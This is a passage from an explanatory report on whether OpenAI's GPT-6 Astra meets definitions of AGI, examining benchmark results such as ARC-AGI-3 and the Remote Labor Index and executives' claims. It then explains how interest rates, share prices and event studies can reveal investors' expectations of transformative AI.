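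| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Arrival | Almost all human cognitive tasks | A common informal definition |
| Huang, March 2026 | Arrival, from a seller of AI chips | A company worth over $1 billion | Fridman |

The complaint about critics has some truth. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after every advance, including those in chess and Go. Marcus's multiplication example went out of date, since GPT-5 later got full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks scale, and by then he was citing other failures. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, also drew up ten tasks to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" more concrete. One of the tasks, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

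The complaint does not fit the ARC benchmarks, even though a harder test appeared soon after o3 did well on the first. ARC Prize had been working on the second version since 2022 and had said repeatedly that passing the first would not amount to AGI. In remarks about o3 that Zvi quotes, Noam Brown saw a long history of people calling a benchmark a test of superintelligence and then being underwhelmed by the model that beat it. He also acknowledged that ARC's makers had always been clear, and that other people had assumed too much. The complaint does not fit Marcus's reply to the 2023 essay either, because he had published his reliability requirement before the essay appeared.

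Replacing a test is also different from raising the standard. Kahn recounts that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a Turing test competition in 2014 despite having few human abilities. A school whose pupils have seen the exam paper can set a new one without making it harder. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept this principle, agreeing that a model's success in a law exam means less than a person's because developers often train models on questions of exactly that type.

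The complaint about claimants fits Cowen best, since he named no standard before he saw o3. It also fits Kazemi, whose definition leaves out what o1 lacked. It partly fits Huang, who didn't choose the billion-dollar test but read it leniently when he pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever". It doesn't fit Microsoft's researchers, who applied an older standard and reported that GPT-4 fell short. The complaint only partly fits Chen and colleagues. Their definition resembles the one Shane Legg uses, an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", but they interpret it in ways that favour language models.

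The disputes could continue even if everyone kept their standards fixed, because the models are much better at some things than others. Suppose a model outperforms 95% of adults on eight mental abilities but only 10% on two others. It meets Kazemi's standard because it is better than most humans at most tasks, but it fails any standard that requires a system to match the typical adult on every ability. A later model that outperforms 99% of adults on the first eight abilities and 20% on the other two would still meet Kazemi's standard and fail the others.

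## Did GPT-6 Astra meet any definition of AGI?

GPT-6 Astra met some undemanding definitions of AGI, as earlier models had. It beat most people on the best-known test of learning, but it fell well short of the standard in OpenAI's Charter on tests of paid work. The two executives who linked the model to AGI in September 2026 did not say which definition they meant.

### What Brockman and Huang said

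At OpenAI's launch briefing on September 3, Greg Brockman predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes a more direct statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left readers "to decide for themselves" whether the model qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

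When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman, the company's president, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (New Stack, reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, though OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't mention AGI.

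On Sunday, September 6, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to a claim that Abilene, Texas, was "the birthplace of AGI", made by the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Brockman shared Huang's post but made a weaker claim, writing that "we're now moving into the AGI era", whether people dated it to this model, the last one or the next one, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

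The AGI Society noted on September 10 that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang and accused him of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Huang had accepted two definitions of AGI before he wrote the post. In 2024, he was willing to count software that did slightly better than most people on professional exams. Astra presumably meets that definition, but GPT-4 had already passed a simulated bar exam in 2023. The second definition, from March 2026, was building a billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could do this in theory, but that it remains "a hypothetical" until someone builds such a company with an AI model or an AI agent builds one alone.

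### Learning: 99.9% or 62.7%?

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

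ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries only the notes it writes from one request to the next and loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted harness keeps that reasoning and compresses it when the record gets long.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
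|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setting hardly mattered with the adapted harness but mattered a great deal with the standard one, probably because the standard harness forced Astra to put much of its effort into reconstructing what it had already worked out. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models process) with the adapted one.

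The table may also explain a minor controversy over the score. Live Science repeats a Fortune report that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the published version 99.9%. The table lists those scores for the maximum and high settings respectively, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one run with a better one. Choosing the best of six runs raises the reported score, though here by only a point or so.

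There is a good case for the lower score. Every company's model runs in the same standard harness, so the results are comparable, and deciding what is worth writing down is part of learning.

The case for the higher score is that the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. The adapted harness only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, without adding any information about the games. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman dismissed how a system stores its memories as a detail and said what mattered was whether it could learn from its user and adapt.

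*AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) treats both scores as genuine. The lower one comes closer to measuring the model alone, while the higher one measures a whole system that engineers have optimised. The higher score seems fairer for comparing the system with people, because both keep their memories. The standard harness is better for comparing companies.

The choice of harness can determine which company is ahead. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness. If the standard harness is the right test, Anthropic's model has the better claim to being AGI.

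With the adapted harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model learns how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

This efficiency refers to the number of moves, not the cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is more than $170 a game even if it covered all 110 private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

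Astra learned the games in ARC Prize's benchmark as efficiently as people do, but they test one kind of skill, and ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill. ARC Prize is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and, it says, don't represent the complexity of the real world. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, 2026) that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

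In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was unusually complimentary about how Astra played. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he called this result vindicating. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks.

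### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which compares AI agents' work with that of paid freelancers, is the test closest to the definition in OpenAI's Charter. In the results that Anthropic published in November, Astra matched or beat the freelancer on about 21% of projects. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it reported about the same score for its own Claude Opus 5.5. Its newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

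A score of 21% means Astra did worse than the freelancer on nearly four projects in five. These projects are a sample of remote work, and Astra might do better at other jobs. But anyone who thinks it met the Charter's definition would have to explain why it did so badly on one of the few tests that directly compare AI with paid professionals.

OpenAI's own figures don't show whether Astra outperforms people. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete a business process with many steps. These scores show progress towards autonomy,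 but comparing Astra with people would require knowing how experienced staff score on the same tests.

吴 reads the results as showing that Astra approaches or exceeds human performance where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails at long processes with vague goals. Much office work consists of such processes.

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, reported less impressive results than ARC Prize. According to Live Science, Astra scored 61 on the company's general index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored 61, so any case for calling Astra AGI based on the index would apply equally to Sol. Astra also ranked lower than Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Improvement by rivals could explain the lower rank, but not the unchanged index score.

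Price is another problem for an economic definition. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, and Live Science reports that Astra cost about 75% more per task on general tests. In software engineering, though, Astra needed only about a third as many tokens, so an average coding job would have cost slightly less than with Sol.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that current models were astounding but "absolutely" not AGI. He had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This illustrates why the Charter requires autonomy, but it is weak evidence about Astra, a later model that OpenAI designed to be better at this kind of task.

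### The range of human abilities

Nobody has published a full profile of Astra's mental abilities. The AGI Society tried to fill the gap by compiling a table of tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and looking for Astra's results on each. The tests include Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain; and the employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people do. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the table has evidence only from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society concluded that Astra had never been tested directly on some proposed dimensions of intelligence. Nobody could therefore have based a declaration of AGI on a full set of results, although the missing results aren't evidence that Astra would fail.

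The AGI Society also included the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage wrote for a bet about AI in 2027. Marcus sorts them by difficulty in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. Marcus and Brundage treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. According to Business Today, Marcus thought Astra passed only one or two.

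Marcus answered Huang with a list of tasks that partly describes superintelligence. To pass eight of them, a system must do at least two of the four hardest, which almost no human could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* therefore accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had earlier helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult.

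Forrester is right about the pass mark, but Marcus's count would be damaging even without the hardest tasks. If Astra can do at most two of the ten, it fails at least two of the four that ordinary adults can do. But the count is Marcus's own judgement rather than a test result, and it may be too low. One of the four hardest tasks is to turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI used Astra for this kind of work within days of its release.

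A cognitive definition also requires a system to recognise what it doesn't know. OpenAI reported that Astra invented facts in 4.2% of cases on an internal test, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis' test, which clearly counts errors differently, the rate fell from 92% to 51%. Live Science reported that OpenAI changed its 4.2% figure to 2.0% after the launch and then back again, which two researchers at Stanford University criticised.

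On Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, Astra is certainly an "Emerging AGI", as ChatGPT was in 2023. Forrester's view that AGI has arrived but is barely competent suggests the next level, "Competent AGI", which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Astra plausibly meets this requirement, since the scale doesn't require physical skills or strength in every area. But a system must demonstrate this performance to earn the level, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to test.

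### The best case for Brockman

Brockman's claim is stronger if we take "the AGI era" literally, as a period. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares Astra to the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era although it couldn't do most of what phones do now. On this view, Astra could begin the AGI era without passing every test, as long as it marked the point at which one system became broadly useful enough that later models look like improvements on it.

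Some evidence is consistent with calling GPT-6 Astra AGI. The same model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, operated ordinary software, drafted contracts and laid out circuit boards. It also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and Axios reports that it set new records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, where the best score had been about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. It also solved the one problem in the tier that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

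Few people who debated AGI ten years ago would have expected the definition to exclude a system like GPT-6 Astra. Critics who say Astra isn't AGI because it fails at some office tasks should also say how many failures they would accept, since people also do some tasks well and others badly.

OpenAI's most famous result that week was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which it published on September 8. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof, while Astra wrote it in a form that a computer could check. OpenAI therefore had a more capable model than the one Brockman and Huang were describing.

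One would also expect AI to be strongest in mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. Brockman himself had set a broader standard in the spring, when he said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He thought AGI would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra's scores of 72.6% at operating a computer and 41.4% at business processes fall far short of that standard, even allowing for the difficulty of the tests.

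The other weakness is that no result could count against Brockman's version of the claim. He said in the Stratechery interview that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", so if Astra falls short, he can point to its successor. That is a reasonable way to describe gradual progress, but it gives outsiders no specific event to check.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

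The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it hardly matters whether a model such as Astra is AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), written after the release of o3, they say there is no threshold of ability at which AI suddenly transforms the economy. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and immediately changed what a government could do. A company's announcement of AGI, they argue, gives businesses and policymakers no comparable reason to act right away.

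Their argument depends on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. Employers have to find out where a system is reliable, redesign jobs around it, train their staff and settle who is liable for its mistakes. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. If AI spreads in a similar way, its effects will depend on thousands of such decisions, and the date on which a model passed some test will not be visible in economic statistics. 吴 cites a similar view from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point, even afterwards.

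One reply is that AI could spread much faster than motors did. Brockman told Stratechery that companies used to need special software to connect AI to each of their programs, and many programs could not be connected at all. A model that uses a screen, keyboard and mouse can work with whatever software a company already has. This removes only one of the delays, and Brockman acknowledged that businesses would still need ways to limit, supervise and track what the models do.

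A better reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for other companies to adopt anything. A lab can immediately use a new model to help develop the next one. OpenAI said that earlier models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Brockman also said that one of OpenAI's models had improved the design of a chip OpenAI was designing. With a month left before the deadline, the engineers let the model keep finding improvements instead of stopping to understand the ones it had made, because they could verify that the design was correct. If a model became good enough to do most of a lab's research, progress could speed up within months, long before most offices had reorganised.

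Siegler thinks progress of this kind would matter far more than a declaration of AGI. It would be a real threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption would not apply to it in the same way, although chips and the time needed to run experiments would still limit the pace. But it is a different threshold from AGI, because a system might automate most AI research and still fail at half of all freelance projects, and a system that matched the typical adult at everything might be no use in a laboratory.

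## How can prices show whether investors expect AGI?

Bond and share prices reflect what investors expect to happen to growth, profits and the value of their own savings, so they can't show whether investors think a model such as GPT-6 Astra meets a definition of AGI. Economists have studied these expectations by working out what beliefs would produce the current level of interest rates, and by measuring how prices change when news about AI arrives.

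### The interest-rate equation

Suppose a saver can spend $100 today or lend it to the government for a year by buying an inflation-protected bond. The real interest rate she needs before she will wait has four parts:

- Impatience (ρ): she would rather have things sooner, so she wants some interest even if nothing else changes.
- Growth (γg): if she expects to be richer next year, an extra $100 will matter less to her then. Here g is the expected growth of her spending, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as she gets richer. When γ is 1, a 1% rise in spending makes an extra dollar worth about 1% less to her. When γ is 2, it makes the dollar worth about 2% less.
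- Uncertainty (−½γ²σ²): if her future spending is uncertain, she saves more as a precaution and accepts a lower rate. The standard deviation σ measures how widely growth might vary.
- The chance that savings become useless (λ): if there is a 1% chance each year of an event after which money is worthless to her, she wants about one extra percentage point of interest to make up for it.

Together they give the real interest rate:

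r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + λ

The formula follows from requiring that the saver be indifferent between spending and lending. If C₀ is her spending this year and C₁ her spending next year, she is indifferent when

1 = exp(r − ρ − λ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^−γ]

where E means the expected value. If the growth rate follows a bell curve, that expected value is exp(−γg + ½γ²σ²), and taking logarithms gives the formula.

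The table shows what happens when impatience is 1% and λ starts at zero.

| Case | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth 2%, σ 2% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Growth 10%, σ 2% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Growth 10%, σ 10% | 10.5% | 19.0% |
| Growth 2%, σ 2%, λ up by one point | 4.0% | 5.9% |

Raising growth from 2% to 10% adds 8 percentage points to the rate if γ is 1 and 16 if γ is 2, while each extra point of λ adds one point in both cases. Uncertainty (σ) usually makes little difference. If γ is 2, σ would have to reach about 28% to cancel the effect of the faster growth.

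These figures assume that investors are sure about average growth. When they aren't, long-term rates respond much less. With γ at 1, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today if growth will average 2%, and about $4 if it will average 10%. Those prices correspond to yields of 3% and 11%. If investors think the two outcomes are equally likely, the bond is worth about $22, which is a yield of 5%, well below the 7% midpoint. A one-in-ten chance of 10% growth would raise the yield only from 3% to about 3.3%. A low 30-year rate is therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but weak evidence that they rule one out.

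### Why extinction and plenty look the same

A person who expects to die next year has no reason to save, and neither does a person who expects to have everything she wants. Both possibilities raise λ in the equation. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call them "doom" and "bliss" and show that in a standard model they affect the price of every asset identically. An extra dollar has no value in either case, so investors today will pay nothing for a promise to deliver one then.

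Researchers can in principle use prices to distinguish a change in λ from a change in ordinary growth. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi suggest comparing two assets that pay out on the same date, one safe and one risky. If λ rises, both lose the same percentage of their value, because neither is worth anything after doom or bliss. If the ratio of their prices changes, investors must have revised their views about futures in which money still matters.

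### The argument from low interest rates

In an online post in January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this theory to argue that markets did not expect advanced AI soon. They turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and revised it in June 2026.

They consider "transformative AI", which they define as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. Most definitions of AGI require much less. A system could match a typical adult on every mental ability and still cost too much, or spread too slowly, to produce 30% growth. Investors could therefore believe AGI is close without expecting transformative AI.

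Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI might arrive in any year. They took the yearly chances from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed that transformative AI would bring either extinction (a 15% chance) or 30% growth (an 85% chance). The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's chances. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

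Shorter timelines made the gap much larger. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would have added 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance within five years would have added 13. But a 10% chance by 2043 would have added only half a point, which would be hard to notice among the other influences on interest rates.

Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moved the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After a decade or two of 30% growth, people would be so rich that an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them, so the boom affects a 30-year bond in nearly the same way as extinction. Both act like λ, so a 50% chance within five years, or about 13% a year, adds 13 percentage points.

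Chow and colleagues thought markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. They concluded that either the technology was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

Chow and colleagues' argument requires that interest rates rise with expected growth. To test this, they compared real rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth, using survey data from 89 countries. They measured real rates with inflation-protected bonds where these existed, and elsewhere subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates tended to rise by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the measure, and by about half a point on average.

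The estimates all have the expected sign, but changes in growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. The main results also exclude observations in which a country's growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. The link is therefore best established for small revisions, but Chow and colleagues apply it to an increase of nearly 30 points. According to Roytburg, Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth adds about one point to real rates. That is roughly twice the average of Halperin's own estimates, but even half a point per point of growth would make an expected 30% boom easy to see in real rates.

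Earlier studies had found a weak or negative link between interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to poor estimates of expected inflation, which researchers often extrapolated from past inflation. They also argue that expected growth drives rates over decades, but that over a year or two, high rates go with low growth because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy.

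Evidence about extinction is harder to find, so the paper uses studies of people who learned that they might die early or live longer. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives, but someone who expects to die may still save for her children, which would be pointless if everyone were going to die.

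Real rates have risen since 2022. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 years or more. He thought this was still far too low to suggest that investors expected growth of 10% or 30%, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

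Expectations of faster growth explain at most part of the rise. Halperin thinks monetary policy explains much of it, and growing government debt is another common explanation. Halperin also thinks AI companies are pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, but a company can borrow for a data centre because it expects good profits, whether or not anyone expects AGI. According to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), lower housing investment is offsetting the effect of the data centres for now.

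### Objections and replies

A commenter on the original post objected that prices reflect only what traders have considered, and that traders had not considered transformative AI at all. Another commenter replied that this wouldn't matter, because other investors could profit from any important probability that traders ignored. Chow and colleagues estimated the size of that profit using the roughly $17 trillion of US government bonds held by private investors. A three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the bonds' value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity accounted for slightly more than half of that loss, so a rise in long-term rates alone would earn about $1 trillion for investors who had bet on it.

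Market prices can reveal secret information. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed in the 1950s that lithium producers' shares had risen 461% after news of hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had stayed flat. He correctly inferred that the bombs used lithium, which was still secret. But someone who bought lithium shares could profit within months, while a bet on long-term interest rates might take ten years to pay off. Another commenter pointed out that traders at Jane Street don't make such long-term bets with the firm's money.

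Another problem with the bet is that if transformative AI makes savings worthless, it makes the winnings worthless too. A trader therefore profits only if other investors change their minds well before it arrives, while she still has time to spend the money. Chow and colleagues reply that she could borrow instead. If she expects a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest, her expected repayment is only $5, so she gains even if other investors never change their minds. In practice, few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at anything close to the government's rate, so their borrowing can't raise that rate much.

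There is also an economic objection to the theory itself, which is that most people would still want to save if only a small elite became rich. Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting almost everyone. Other economists have modelled unequal gains, with opposite results for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour it controls, and the resulting competition for wealth raises interest rates in advance. But *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model in which the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

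Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", and the kind of growth does matter. If AI produced only more of the goods people already have, extra money would quickly become less useful to them. If it produced a treatment that added 30 healthy years to a person's life, people might save more than ever to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra money valuable indefinitely. In that case, a boom would not raise interest rates, although a risk of extinction still would.

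### Why share prices are harder to read

A government bond promises fixed payments, so its price changes only when investors change how much they value future money or how likely they think the government is to pay. A company's share price also changes when investors revise their forecasts of its profits. If investors come to expect an AI boom, they may forecast higher profits, which raises share prices, but also value future money less, which lowers them.

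Suppose investors expect a company to earn $100 in 20 years and nothing before then. At a real interest rate of 3%, that profit is worth about $55 today. If investors then raise their forecast of annual economic growth from 2% to 10%, and γ is 1, the interest rate rises to 11% and the same $100 is worth about $12. But if the company's profit grows in line with the economy, it will be about 4.5 times as large, which brings its value today back to roughly $55. The share price hardly changes, even though investors expect much faster growth. If γ were above 1, the share price would fall.

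Economists disagree about γ. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgages that implies a value of about 10. At that value, news of faster growth would sharply reduce average share prices. Many asset-pricing models use values below 1, in which case the same news would raise share prices.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates but makes shares less valuable. A rise in share prices could therefore mean that investors expect more growth or that they have become less worried about extinction.

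It is also unclear who would keep the profits from AGI. If several labs built equally good systems, competition could push prices down until most of the benefit went to customers. Halperin told Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up like Uber and Lyft, which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. A government might also tax the profits heavily or take over the company earning them. And while OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, good news for them might have been bad news for their listed competitors.

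AI shares could even rise because people are afraid of AI. The economist Andrew Chen, whose work Andrews and Farboodi cite, suggests that investors may buy them as a hedge, an investment that pays off when other things go badly. For example, an office worker might think there is a 10% chance that AI will halve her income. With γ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her after that loss as it is now. A share that paid $100 if the loss happened and nothing otherwise would have an expected payoff of $10, but she would be willing to pay up to $20 for it. An economist who ignored the extra value of money after the loss would conclude from the $20 price that she thought the chance of it was 20%.

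Share prices can still be informative if we compare companies. A change in interest rates affects most shares, so if chip makers rise by 5% while the market stays flat, investors have probably learned something about chip makers. Such comparisons help identify which companies investors expect to gain, but not whether they expect an economic transformation.

### How an event study works

Because many things affect the level of a price, researchers often look at how it changes around a particular piece of news. An event study does this for share prices in five steps.

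1. Choose the dates. They should be days when investors learned something new, and researchers should choose them by a fixed rule before looking at prices. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the days when prices jumped.
2. Choose the event window, the trading days over which to measure the change. It might run from the day before the news to the day after.
3. Estimate the return that each share would have had without the news. Researchers usually compare the share's past returns with the market's. The result is its beta, the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves by 1%.
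4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one to get the abnormal return, and add up the abnormal returns over the window.
5. Repeat the calculation for placebo dates, chosen at random, to see how often chance alone produces a result as large.

Suppose a share rises by 3% on the day of a model release, and the market rises by 1%. The share has a beta of 1.5, so we would expect it to rise by 1.5%. The other 1.5% is the abnormal return.

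A 1.5% abnormal return is not clear evidence of a reaction to the release if the share's abnormal returns typically vary by 2% a day (their standard deviation). If those returns follow a bell curve, the share would move at least 1.5% up or down on about 45% of ordinary days, or about 450 of 1,000 placebo dates. The abnormal return would have to be nearly 4% for chance to produce one that large less than one time in 20.

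Averaging over more events makes an effect easier to detect because random moves tend to cancel out. With 16 separate releases, the standard deviation of the average abnormal return would be 0.5%, so chance would rarely produce an average of 1.5%. Longer windows add noise, raising the standard deviation for a single event from 2% over one day to about 3.5% over three days and about 11% over 31 days, where an effect of 1.5% would be indistinguishable from chance.

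For government bonds, researchers can compare changes in yields directly, without estimating a beta. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) compares average daily changes inside three-day windows with those on all other days. Andrews and Farboodi use two kinds of placebo. In one, they redraw the release dates at random within the same calendar year, to account for some years having more releases than others. In the other, they shift all the dates forwards or backwards together, which keeps the gaps between releases the same.

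### What can go wrong

Even finding the right date can be difficult. Christensen and Rudebusch started from the list that Andrews and Farboodi used, but had to move one Google release seven weeks earlier, from January 30, 2025, to December 11, 2024. Some announcements also come when markets are closed. Jensen Huang declared AGI on a Sunday and the next day was a US holiday, so investors in New York could first respond on Tuesday, September 8, the same day OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

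Information about a model can leak before its official release date. Labs often give outside experts early access, and Andrews and Farboodi find that yields began to move before releases. If a share rises by 4% on rumours and then by 1% when the model comes out, a one-day window misses most of the reaction. A window that starts weeks earlier would capture the earlier rise, but also any price changes caused by other news in those weeks.

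Andrews and Farboodi measure changes over 31 and 61 days, partly because investors may need time to work out what a new model means. Christensen and Rudebusch prefer three days. They argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to react fast, and that a long window is more likely to include unrelated economic news. But even a short window can include such news. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude 4 and the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would add heavily to government debt, so no window can separate the effects of the two events on daily bond prices.

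Over many events, unrelated news should cancel out unless it tends to arrive at the same time as AI releases. Researchers can also control for the news they know about, such as inflation reports and central bank meetings, though these controls are never complete.

Windows can also overlap. Andrews and Farboodi study 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, a period with about 775 trading days. Thirty separate windows of 31 trading days would need 930. If yields fell in a week that belonged to three windows, a simple average would count the fall three times. They use a regression to divide the changes between neighbouring releases, but overlapping windows still provide less independent evidence than 30 separate ones would.

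With so few events, one week of unusually large price moves can produce the whole result. A useful check is to repeat the analysis without each event in turn, and Andrews and Farboodi leave out up to three at once.

Researchers also choose which labs to cover, which bonds to study and how long a window to use, so they can run many different tests. Suppose they test 20 unrelated series and call a result significant if chance would produce it one time in 20. Even if AI news has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will look significant. Yields on different bonds tend to move together, so the chance would be lower in a bond study, but a single significant result among many tests is still weak evidence.

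Finally, investors may learn about AI gradually, from company earnings, rumours and their own use of it, rather than on a particular day. They may also react late to old news. The economist Sebastian Hillenbrand found that almost the entire fall in long-term US yields between 1989 and 2021 happened within three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings. One explanation is that the meetings prompted investors to think about long-term trends they already had evidence for. Christensen and Rudebusch checked whether the same thing explained the rise in rates since 2020 and found that it did not.

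### Surprise and belief

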